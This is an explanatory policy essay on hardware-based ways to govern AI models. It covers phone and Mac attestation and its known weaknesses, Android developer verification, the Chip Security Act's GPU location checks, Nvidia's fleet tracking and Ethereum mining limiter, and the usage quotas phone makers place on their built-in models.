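Attestation wouldn't reveal that this had happened. A phone that runs a downloaded model inside an ordinary app still has its approved operating system, so its start-up result is still green. Play Integrity can optionally warn about a few kinds of risky app, such as those that capture the screen, but its verdicts don't cover which AI models are on a phone.

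A government could go further and require operating systems to run only models with a permit. The operating system would need a way to recognise a model. It could compare a file's digital fingerprint with a list of forbidden ones, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A list of allowed fingerprints would be harder to evade, but it would have to include every small model in a photo editor, keyboard or spam filter. Owners could also avoid the rule by replacing the operating system, which is generally possible on PCs.

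### Why PCs are harder

A phone normally arrives locked to one operating system approved by the manufacturer, and its owner doesn't have the full administrative control that a PC owner usually has. Recent Windows PCs contain a security chip that can record which software started, but they come from many manufacturers, and people install whatever programs, drivers and operating systems they like.

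Apple brought App Attest to the Mac only in 2026, with macOS 27, even though it makes both the computers and the operating system. The Mac version requires full security mode, which checks the operating system, and System Integrity Protection, which stops unauthorised code from changing protected parts of the system. Both are on by default. An owner can turn System Integrity Protection off, but a server that checks the attestation will detect the change. That may be enough of a deterrent for an app that needs its server, but it doesn't deter someone who runs a downloaded model offline, because no server checks the device.

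Open operating systems such as Linux raise a further difficulty because anybody may change them and build a new version. To recognise approved versions, a server needs a list that somebody keeps up to date. GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android, is a small-scale example. Its phones normally start in the yellow state, and its *Attestation compatibility guide* publishes the fingerprints of its start-up keys so that developers can accept them. The guide also advises developers to set up a regular process for adding fingerprints as GrapheneOS supports new phones. This is manageable for one careful project, but much less so for every version of Linux that people build at home.

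### What a valid attestation leaves out

An Android attestation describes the phone's state when its hardware created the key. An attacker who takes over the operating system afterwards doesn't change the result of the start-up check. The certificate includes the patch date because security patches reduce this risk, but they don't help against a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

Apple says that a compromised device could still pass its checks. It could also produce valid attestations for modified apps on other devices. To help detect this, Apple gives developers an approximate count of the keys a device has attested for their app in the past 30 days. Google's newer certificates include a similar count, covering all the certificates it has issued to a device. A count in the thousands is suspicious, but a phone that produces a few attestations for friends would probably look normal.

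Attestation also doesn't show what people ask the model or how it answers. A server can learn that its own app is on the phone, and infer that the app's filter is there too, but a company would need telemetry to find out how people use the model. Microsoft makes a related point about protected memory, which hides weights from the owner of a machine but doesn't stop someone from steering the model into harmful actions through its normal interface.

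*Aegon* (2026), a research proposal, aims to tell publishers something about how AI agents use their pages. When an agent on an Android phone reads a web page, the phone would sign a receipt with a key in StrongBox, and it could send the receipts later in batches. Each publisher would see a different pseudonym for the phone, which prevents publishers from tracking it together. But a signature shows only that a receipt came from a particular phone, not that the software wrote a receipt every time, so the scheme still depends on an app that the user hasn't replaced.

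### How well it has held up

The best-documented weakness on phones is leaked attestation keys. Since Android 8.0, manufacturers have had to install a key from Google on each device at the factory (Barnes and Willden, 2019, *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*). Many phones share each of these batch keys. Some keys have leaked from the manufacturing process, and anyone who has one can sign false statements about a phone. Google says it finds leaked keys on social media and other public sites, and through its own analysis and reports from researchers.

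Google normally revokes a leaked key within several days. Revocation also affects honest owners whose phones have the same key, so Google considers the scale of the disruption and sometimes waits until it can give those phones new keys. Phones that launch with Android 16 don't have factory keys. They receive short-lived keys over the internet, which Google can revoke for a single device. This should fix most of the problem, but only as people replace their phones. A permit server that refused all the older phones would be safer but would turn away many customers.

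Recent attacks on attestation hardware have targeted servers, not phones. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the trusted execution environments that cloud companies use for sensitive work. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke both data secrecy and attestation with equipment that cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight (2025). The third, TEE.fail, defeated the newest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a further attack in September 2026 that cost under $200 and could forge attestations on Intel servers. The researchers don't think a simple software patch can fix it.

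All four attacks need physical access to the machine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such attacks are out of scope, and Intel and AMD gave the same answer about the newest one. Schneier (2025) replies in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is the threat these protections are supposed to cover. Intel's position is fairly reasonable for a cloud company with locked doors and guards, but much less reassuring for personal devices, because the control is meant to restrain their owners. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes the WireTap researchers' advice not to let just anyone's machine join a network as a trusted member. A permit system for consumer devices would constantly have to admit such machines.

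Phones may resist physical attack better than servers. The Android Open Source Project rates StrongBox as highly resistant to direct physical attack and the protected area of the main processor as moderately resistant. But StrongBox protects keys, which is of limited use if the owner can access the decrypted weights in the phone's main memory.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes a flaw that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found in a method for connecting securely to an attested server. The method confirms what software a server runs but not which machine is answering, so a user can check a genuine server and then send data to a malicious one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the software check to the machine, and none prevented this. The flaw affects the system that Meta uses for private AI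 processing in WhatsApp. The model permit avoids the simplest version of the problem because it encrypts the model key to the same device key that the phone attested.

Most Android apps don't use attestation. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) searched 125,421 Android apps for signs of Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet. Roughly 90% had neither. The share was 89.7% among apps with "bank" in their package names and 95% among games. About 2.5% of the banking apps contained Play Integrity. Of the banking apps with either service, three quarters relied only on SafetyNet, which Google had shut down in January 2025. MacDonald and Herwig infer that these apps either never needed the check or let users through when it fails. Some apps may check certificates directly, which the study didn't count, but that is also rare. *KeyDroid* (2025) found that Android apps request attestation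 for about 1% of the keys they create.

The checks may work well despite low adoption. Google has suggested that apps using Play Integrity features see 80% less unauthorised use, although such apps may differ from others in many ways. Apple, however, advises developers against blocking a user because of one failed check, since a reinstalled app or a restored phone can look suspicious. It recommends limiting access and monitoring more closely instead. A model permit is more rigid because the phone either gets the key or doesn't, so a mistaken refusal would lock an honest user out of the model.

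### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 Google also tried to extend attestation from apps to websites. Its proposal, Web Environment Integrity, would have let a website ask the browser for a signed token about a visitor's device and software. Google's *Intent to Prototype*, a notice to developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, described it as a way for websites to get evidence of the integrity of the environment running their pages. Among other things, Google hoped to reduce advertising fraud, in which automated programs pose as human visitors.

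*WEI?*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that some websites would probably block anyone without an approved operating system and browser. It also said that new browsers would find it harder to enter the market, which Google's own employees had acknowledged. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) similarly objects, in hindsight, that whoever issued the attestations would have decided which systems were acceptable. Mozilla also had a commercial interest because it makes a rival browser, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

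In November 2023 Google told the Chromium developers that it was dropping the proposal after considering their feedback and would remove the code. It kept a much narrower experiment to help media companies check that their content was playing in a trustworthy app (Google, 2023). The checks inside apps continued as before.

### Independent Android systems

Attestation was already excluding unusual systems on Android, as some had feared. Play Integrity's "device" verdict requires a certified manufacturer's operating system. A locked, fully patched phone running GrapheneOS can therefore fail, while a phone with its original software may pass with patches several years old, because only the "strong" verdict requires recent patches. When Google tightened the verdicts in May 2025, Android Authority warned that some apps might stop working for people who had modified their phones or installed another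 version of Android.

GrapheneOS accepts attestation in principle, but it asks developers to check Android's hardware certificates directly and accept GrapheneOS's published fingerprints. It says that Play Integrity has to suit the "lowest common denominator" of devices. This criticism seems fair if the goal is security, although Google's service is much less work for a developer. If a government relied on Google's verdicts for AI, it would also be relying on Google to decide which operating systems are acceptable. The people excluded would include many who are comfortable installing their own software and could therefore run an open-weight model instead.

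### Developer verification

In August 2025, Google announced developer verification, which checks who makes an app. Anyone who distributes Android apps, in Google's store or elsewhere, must give a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and in some cases government-issued proof of identity. Certified Android phones would no longer install unregistered apps in the normal way. Google has so far kept the plan despite opposition.

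Android Authority's *Android's new developer verification rollout begins, sideloading changes are next* gives Google's security case for verifying developers' identities. Google's internal analysis found malware over 90 times more common in apps installed from outside the Play Store (sideloaded apps) than in apps from the store. Google blames anonymity, which lets a banned developer come back under another name. The comparison doesn't show how much malware an identity check would prevent, since Google also screens apps in its store and criminals can use other people's identities. Still, making it harder for banned developers to return is a sensible way to deal with repeat offenders.

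Open-source developers objected that the plan would effectively end sideloading. In November 2025 Google agreed to provide an "advanced flow" for experienced users, Jacobs reports in *Android won't kill sideloading after all*. Business Standard's *Google kicks off Android developer verification process, shares timeline* lists the steps. The user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is telling them to do this, restarts the phone to cut off any scammer on the line, and signs in again. They then wait a day and confirm with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. After that they can install unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. People can also still install apps from a connected computer with ADB, a developer tool.

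The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that the worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 with seven distributors, including Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and Xiaomi, and will spread to every source of apps over several months. Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs. Students and hobbyists can share apps with up to 50 devices without a fee or an identity check. Despite these concessions, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) calls the changes contentious, and open-source groups worry that the extra steps will discourage people from using independent software.

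Google probably succeeded here, after failing with Web Environment Integrity, partly because it already controls which phones count as certified, could point to scams that ordinary people worry about, and let the people most likely to complain opt out. A government that wanted device controls for AI might conclude that people will accept a check if they can opt out of it, but someone who wants an unrestricted model would do just that.

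The rules apply to apps, not to model weights. Once a user has installed a registered app that can run downloaded models, they can load any weights that fit on the phone. But Google will need to be able to identify the app's developer, unless the user goes through the advanced flow or another exception. A government that wanted to stop most phones from running unapproved models could press Google to refuse to register these apps, which would be far easier than finding every copy of the weights. Google has announced no such plan, and the same pressure would have little effect on Windows or Linux laptops, where the larger models run.

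## The Chip Security Act and location checks on graphics processors

Larger models on laptops and desktops run mostly on graphics processors, chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Nvidia, the best-known maker of these chips, is an American company that Congress can regulate directly. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, is the closest thing in American politics to compulsory attestation in AI hardware. Its sponsors want to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China, so the bill would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country. The most discussed method is a location check, in which the chip proves its identity to a server that times the reply.

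### How a reply shows distance

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains the method, called delay-based location verification, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It doesn't use GPS, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur:

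1. A trusted computer at a known place in the city, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which confirms that this particular chip replied.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the distance d in kilometres can be no more than:

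d ≤ 300 × t / 2 = 150 × t

A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, where market traders have openly sold controlled Nvidia chips, because Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip is probably much closer than 1,500 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in empty space and cables don't run straight.

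The owner of a chip can delay its reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in China can't pass for one in Malaysia by manipulating the timing. But an honest owner with a slow connection may be unable to prove where a chip is. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, a range that includes most of China. Each millisecond the chip spends signing adds another 150 kilometres. That hardly matters in Kuala Lumpur, but Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a check there would have less than a millisecond for the request, the signing and the reply.

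Landmark servers therefore have to be near the chips. IAPS estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. It might cost less, because a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service.

The check has other limits. Someone who extracted a chip's private key could put it on a computer in Malaysia, which would then respond to location checks in place of the chip in China. A smuggler could also leave the chip disconnected, and the authorities would know that it was missing but not where it was. A chip that a Chinese company rents over the internet passes the check because it really is in Malaysia. The Commerce Department addressed such rentals in a separate rule in November 2026.

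### What the bill requires

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced by the Republican Tom Cotton, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every controlled AI chip before export. Licensed exporters would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with.

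The department would then have studied further mechanisms and, within two more years, required any it judged appropriate. The study had to cover "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. These resemble the monitoring and off-switches that researchers have proposed, and would have been much more intrusive than a location check.

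Bill Huizenga, the Republican who introduced the House version, had filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2025) by the end of August 2025 that lengthened the deadline to a year. In June 2026 he filed a longer version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), which the table compares with the original Senate bill.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
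|---|---|---|
| First step | Compulsory location checks | An assessment of possible methods, their costs and incentives for industry to adopt them, with a report within 210 days |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Acceptable methods | Location verification | On-site audits, a reliable company's periodic statements, timed location checks, or other methods that the department approves |
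| Later additions to study | Methods against tampering, workload checks, changing how illegally acquired chips function | Methods against tampering, and others that the department chooses |
| Waiver | None | Allowed if the rule would unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security |

The amendment still contains a requirement, but the requirement must be consistent with the assessment's recommendations and can be met without any signature from a chip. One listed method, "periodic attestations", refers to a company's assurances that it still has all its chips rather than statements from secure hardware. If the department accepted such assurances or audits from most buyers, the law would produce little hardware attestation.

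Under other clauses, the amendment doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a set area) or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. These clauses don't clearly forbid the department from using another power to require a kill switch. The amendment lets the department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad.

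### Into the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which made the bill seem more urgent. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government only about $12 million up to 2031.

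Committee approval doesn't guarantee a vote in the full House or Senate, so supporters tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. One attempt, Huizenga's June amendment, apparently failed, because the version the House passed contained no comparable measures (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

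The Senate was more receptive. In July, a news article reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that a package of agreed changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and give Congress more control over those sales, while the MATCH Act targets foreign sales of chipmaking equipment. By November all three were in the Senate's version of the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

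Similar measures had failed before. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got the GAIN AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American companies priority in buying AI chips.

Nvidia had much less influence by late 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November and returned 11 days later. The resignation followed reports of affairs, one of them with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. In 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 1 December 2026 he conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

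Two days later Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three measures in the final defence bill. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Her sources said the measures had changed very little in the negotiations. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not published the final text and Congress still had to pass the bill, but the Chip Security Act was much closer to becoming law than at any time since May 2025.

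### Arguments over the bill

The bill's supporters point to the scale of chip smuggling. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a tougher policy on China, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. It also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from China. The group argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, can't keep up.

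Location checks would help detect the usual form of smuggling. Grunewald says that a shell company typically imports the chips legally into Malaysia or a similar country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, so an inspector who arrives later finds nobody to question. Regular checks would show within days that the chips had stopped responding, although by then they might already be in China and working normally.

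The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) began with four sponsors from each party. Outside Congress, the bill has support from the Center for AI Safety's campaign arm, which is mainly concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, from the conservative group Heritage, and from shipment-tracking firms, which have a commercial interest in it. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 also called for the government to explore location checks, which made it harder for opponents to present the idea as hostile to the administration.

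Opponents doubt that the technology is ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about "burdensome" tracking requirements and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any were imposed. Some critics said that a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years, far longer than the bill's 180-day deadline.

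The second objection applies only if the check needs a new design. Petrie, who designed the licensing circuit for chips, says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS researchers think a firmware update could take as little as six months and might cost under $1 million. Huizenga's later version seems a reasonable compromise because it begins with a review much like the one the industry wanted and rules out any requirement to change the hardware.

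Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy also object that such features create vulnerabilities. This is a strong argument against a kill switch, because anyone who gained control of it could shut down many chips at once. It is weaker against a timed reply, in which the chip signs a number with a key it already has and the server can estimate roughly how far away the chip is. This gives the server no access to the data being processed and no power to stop the chip. A flaw in the new firmware could still cause trouble. The government's record of chips and their users might be a greater risk, because foreign spies who obtained it would know where American AI hardware is and who uses it.

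Commercially, Nvidia worries that foreign customers won't trust its chips. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the company about alleged backdoors in its chips, and Transformer suggests that the proposed tracking law had added to their concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches and explained why it considers both a bad idea. The bill required neither, and Chinese officials also had reasons to steer buyers toward domestic chips, so the episode is weak evidence of technical danger. But it shows that a foreign government can object to tracking before any rule requires it.

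If enough customers reacted the same way, they might switch to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, whose chips would be outside the scheme. Transformer's article described Huawei as far behind in quality and scale, which makes a rapid shift unlikely. The waiver in the June 2026 amendment guards against a slower one.

### Nvidia's own tracking software

While Nvidia resisted the bill, it built software that does much of what the bill was meant to achieve. In December 2025 it announced an optional service that data centre customers install themselves. A small program reports each chip's power use, temperature, workload and errors to a website where the customer can monitor them. Nvidia stressed that the program can only read data, that the company would publish the code, and that its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

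The software can also estimate a chip's location from the communication delay between it and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the estimate is about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address. That is usually good enough to identify the country, but it may be least reliable near a border.

Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. By then it included attestation much like that on phones. The chip signs a record of its firmware and settings, and an Nvidia service checks that record daily or on request. The attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

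On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would make the service compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also planned physical inspections. The company did not disclose a penalty for customers who refuse.

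The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. It also shows how a chip maker can impose telemetry without a law, at least on business customers who depend on it for future chips and so have a reason to keep the program running. Nvidia has less leverage over someone who bought one gaming card from a shop, and announcing compulsory tracking for gamers would probably be unpopular.

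Missing reports are also easier to interpret from data centres than from laptops, which stop reporting whenever their owners close the lid. Data-centre chips normally run around the clock with an internet connection, and Nvidia knows roughly how many each customer bought. If 5,000 of them stop reporting, something unusual has happened.

### Are gaming cards covered?

The 2025 bill could have applied to some consumer graphics cards because it defined its scope by products' numbers on the government's list of controlled exports, with no exception for chips sold to gamers. It covered "an integrated circuit classified under Export Control Classification Number 3A090 or 3A001.z", computers under 4A090 or 4A003.z, and products in successor or substantially similar categories.

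Reports at the time pointed out that Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 5090, desktop gaming cards that are also popular for running AI models at home, are in the same controlled category as data-centre chips. Read literally, the bill would have required Nvidia to equip every exported 4090 with a location check. Supporters answered that the bill was aimed at data-centre chips, but the text contained no such limit.

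The June 2026 amendment keeps the export categories but excludes products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". It also requires the Commerce Department to keep revising the definition so that the rules apply only to data-centre products. Under another clause, the section does not direct the department to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States.

The AI OVERWATCH Act has nearly the same exception. As introduced in the U.S. Congress, it excludes any chip or product "not designed or marketed for use in data centers", and a June 2026 version published by the House Rules Committee repeats the exclusion. Without this exclusion, the act's speed thresholds would cover some gaming cards. PRIA's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, a summary of the Senate bill, gives one threshold as a total processing performance of 4,800. Total processing performance is roughly trillions of operations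 a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An RTX 4090 gaming card can do about 660 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 5,300.

Consumer cards are therefore outside both measures, unless the final defence bill has dropped the exceptions. This seems unlikely, since successive versions of AI OVERWATCH and the latest published House text of the Chip Security Act contain them. Some politicians describe the Chip Security Act more broadly. According to Eastland, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports it, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

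The exception depends on how the manufacturer designs and markets a chip, not on how the buyer uses it. A company that filled a warehouse with gaming cards to run AI models would not have to track them. Somebody who bought a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory, advertised specifically for AI, would not have to track it either, because the laptop isn't meant for a data centre. The exception therefore covers the machines most useful for on-device models.

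If Congress later deleted the exception, the location check would still work to some extent on a home computer. A gaming card in Ohio that replied to a landmark server in Chicago after 30 milliseconds must be within 4,500 kilometres of the server, which rules out China. But this is useful only for enforcing export controls, because the reply contains no information about which model the card is running or what the owner has asked it to do. To supervise the model itself, the government would need something like the workload checks in the 2025 bill, which are no longer in the June 2026 amendment.

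A version of the rule that covered personal computers would probably also have far fewer sponsors. The present version mostly affects foreign data-centre operators and a few chip designers, and its supporters can justify it by pointing to China. Monitoring people's own laptops would affect millions of American voters who have no connection with smuggling. Even with Congress already worried about China, Huizenga had to limit the bill to data-centre exports and remove any duty to install a kill switch.

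## Rate limits: Nvidia's mining limiter and phone makers' AI quotas

In 2021 Nvidia programmed gaming graphics cards to detect one type of cryptocurrency mining and run it at half speed. No law required this, and within fifteen months software writers had restored full speed on most of the cards. Apple and Google limit requests to the AI models built into their phones, and those limits are still in place. Phone limits are much easier to enforce because every request passes through the phone maker's own operating system, whereas a graphics card runs any program its owner chooses.

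### Halving the speed of Ethereum mining

Until September 2022, people could earn new coins of the cryptocurrency Ethereum by mining, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle by trying enormous numbers of possible answers. The number of tries per second is the hash rate, usually given in millions (MH/s). Graphics cards are good at this work, and when Ethereum's price soared, miners bought gaming cards faster than Nvidia and its rival AMD could supply them.

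Nvidia announced its mining limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before its RTX 3060 gaming card went on sale. Wuebbling (2021) explained in a company blog post, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, that the card's driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) would detect specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50%. IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* notes that the limiter reacted only to Ethereum's algorithm and close relatives, so miners of many other coins could still use the card at full speed.

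TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an Nvidia spokesman who said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop miners from removing the limit by replacing the driver. The card accepted only drivers and firmware that Nvidia had signed, much as a locked phone starts only software that its manufacturer approves.

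Within three weeks, Nvidia itself undermined the handshake by releasing a test driver that was missing part of the limiter (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The card accepted the driver because the signature was genuine. Nvidia took down the download, but people already had copies, and the driver had no expiry date. Like a developer that regrets publishing its model's weights, Nvidia could not recall them. The damage was limited because some checks in the driver still worked and it ran only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux.

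In May 2021 Nvidia tried again. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* describes new RTX 3060 cards that would not work with the faulty driver. Nvidia also added the limiter to three faster models, the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080, and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that these changes applied only to newly made cards, so people who already owned one of the faster models kept its full mining speed.

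### Defeat and removal

An update to the mining program NBMiner partly bypassed the new version less than three months after its release. The update, dated 15 August 2021, raised the speed of limited cards from 50% to between 68% and 70% of normal, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). For example, the RTX 3060 Ti reached about 60 MH/s without the limiter, half that with it, and up to 41 MH/s after the update (Liu, *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance*).

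TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) reported on 8 May 2022 that NiceHash's mining software restored 100% of the speed on every limited model except the RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080. Soon afterwards, NiceHash restored 90% of the speed on those two, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

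On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. About a month later, users noticed that a new Nvidia driver no longer slowed mining on their cards, a change missing from the release notes (TechPowerUp, *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs*, 13 October). *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports that an RTX 3080 Ti mining a similar coin sped up from 75 to 103 MH/s in PC Gamer's test.

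PC Gamer says the limiter was practically pointless by then, which seems fair for its last months. But earlier, between August 2021 and May 2022, miners who used the partial workaround still lost about 30% of a limited card's speed on Ethereum, though some made up the difference by mining a second coin at the same time. It's hard to know how many more cards reached gamers because of the limiter, since the chip shortage was serious anyway and miners could still buy models without it.

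### Who gained from the limiter

Nvidia said it limited mining so that gamers could buy its cards. *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021) also sets out Nvidia's commercial reasons. Nvidia had introduced a separate line of mining cards, called CMP, which sold for higher prices and had no display outputs, so miners couldn't later resell them to gamers. After an earlier mining boom ended in 2018, used cards had flooded the market and competed with Nvidia's new ones.

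The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021) puts Nvidia's revenue from mining products at $150 million in the first quarter of 2021. But CMP cards were not obviously attractive to miners. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, the fastest one reaches 86 MH/s on 320 watts, while an ordinary RTX 3080 reaches 98 MH/s on 224 watts. The American markets regulator, the SEC (2022), found that Nvidia had failed to tell investors how much mining contributed to its gaming revenue in its 2018 financial year. Nvidia paid a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

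Miners also stood to gain a lot from a program that restored the cards' speed. Smith estimated in March 2021 that an unlimited RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit. If the limiter removed half of that, an operation with 1,000 cards would have lost $2,500 a day.

Unlike the mining limiter, a limit on AI would go against Nvidia's interests, because Nvidia advertises its consumer chips as a way to run AI at home and the limit would make them less valuable. A government would therefore have to force the limit on Nvidia and every other maker of suitable chips, including AMD and Apple. People who run AI models at home usually have less to gain from a workaround than miners did, since most of them don't earn money for each hour their chips run, but some businesses would gain a good deal.

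### Quotas on a phone maker's own model

Apple's *Foundation Models* describes a set of programming tools that lets apps use the language model included in Apple's operating systems. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes Android's equivalent, a system service called AICore that runs one shared copy of Gemini Nano for all apps and keeps the model up to date. In both cases, an app sends a request to the operating system, which runs the model and returns the answer. The operating system can therefore identify which requests are for an AI model, which app sent each one and whether that app is on the screen.

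Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* sets out the stricter limits. AICore blocks requests to Gemini Nano from any app that is not the main app on the screen. An app that sends too many requests in a short time gets a "busy" error. Each app also has a battery-use quota over a longer period, such as a day. Google gives no figures for these quotas.

Apple's limits apply mostly to background use. An Apple engineer explains in *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* that the operating system limits how many requests the model handles at once, so some have to wait, and that an iPhone may slow or cancel excessive requests from the background. Chen, of Apple's developer relations team, writes in *Rate limit exceeded when using Foundation Model framework* that the rate limit applies only if the device is running on battery and the app is in the background. Gubarenko writes in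 *WWDC26*, notes from Apple's 2026 developer conference, that a foreground app on a Mac should face no limit on the local model.

These quotas protect the battery and keep the phone responsive. According to a talk summary on the conference website AI Engineer (2026), Google's Oli Gaymond said that 10 to 20 short uses a day are no concern for battery life, but continuous use can drain the battery quickly. Neither company's quota depends on what the user asks for.

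Apple's server models have a different kind of limit. Their service, Private Cloud Compute, gives each person a daily allowance shared across all apps. In *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, a developer reports being cut off after 786 requests in one day, although 501 in one sitting had caused no trouble. In September 2026, 9to5Mac listed the features for which Apple plans usage limits, with more access for a fee, and all of them rely on servers. This makes commercial sense because Apple pays for computation on its servers, while the owner pays for it on the phone.

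The operating system sometimes limits the wrong requests. One developer wrote on Apple's forum that a browser extension reached the limit after four requests sent 30 seconds apart, each in response to a user action. *Rate limit from SensitiveContentAnalysisML never lifts when using PCC* describes an app that analysed photographs, stopped working after 12 to 18 pictures and recovered only when restarted. The developer fixed the problem by changing how the app displayed one window. Someone who replied on the forum, apparently a member of Apple's staff, guessed that the system had treated the work as background activity.

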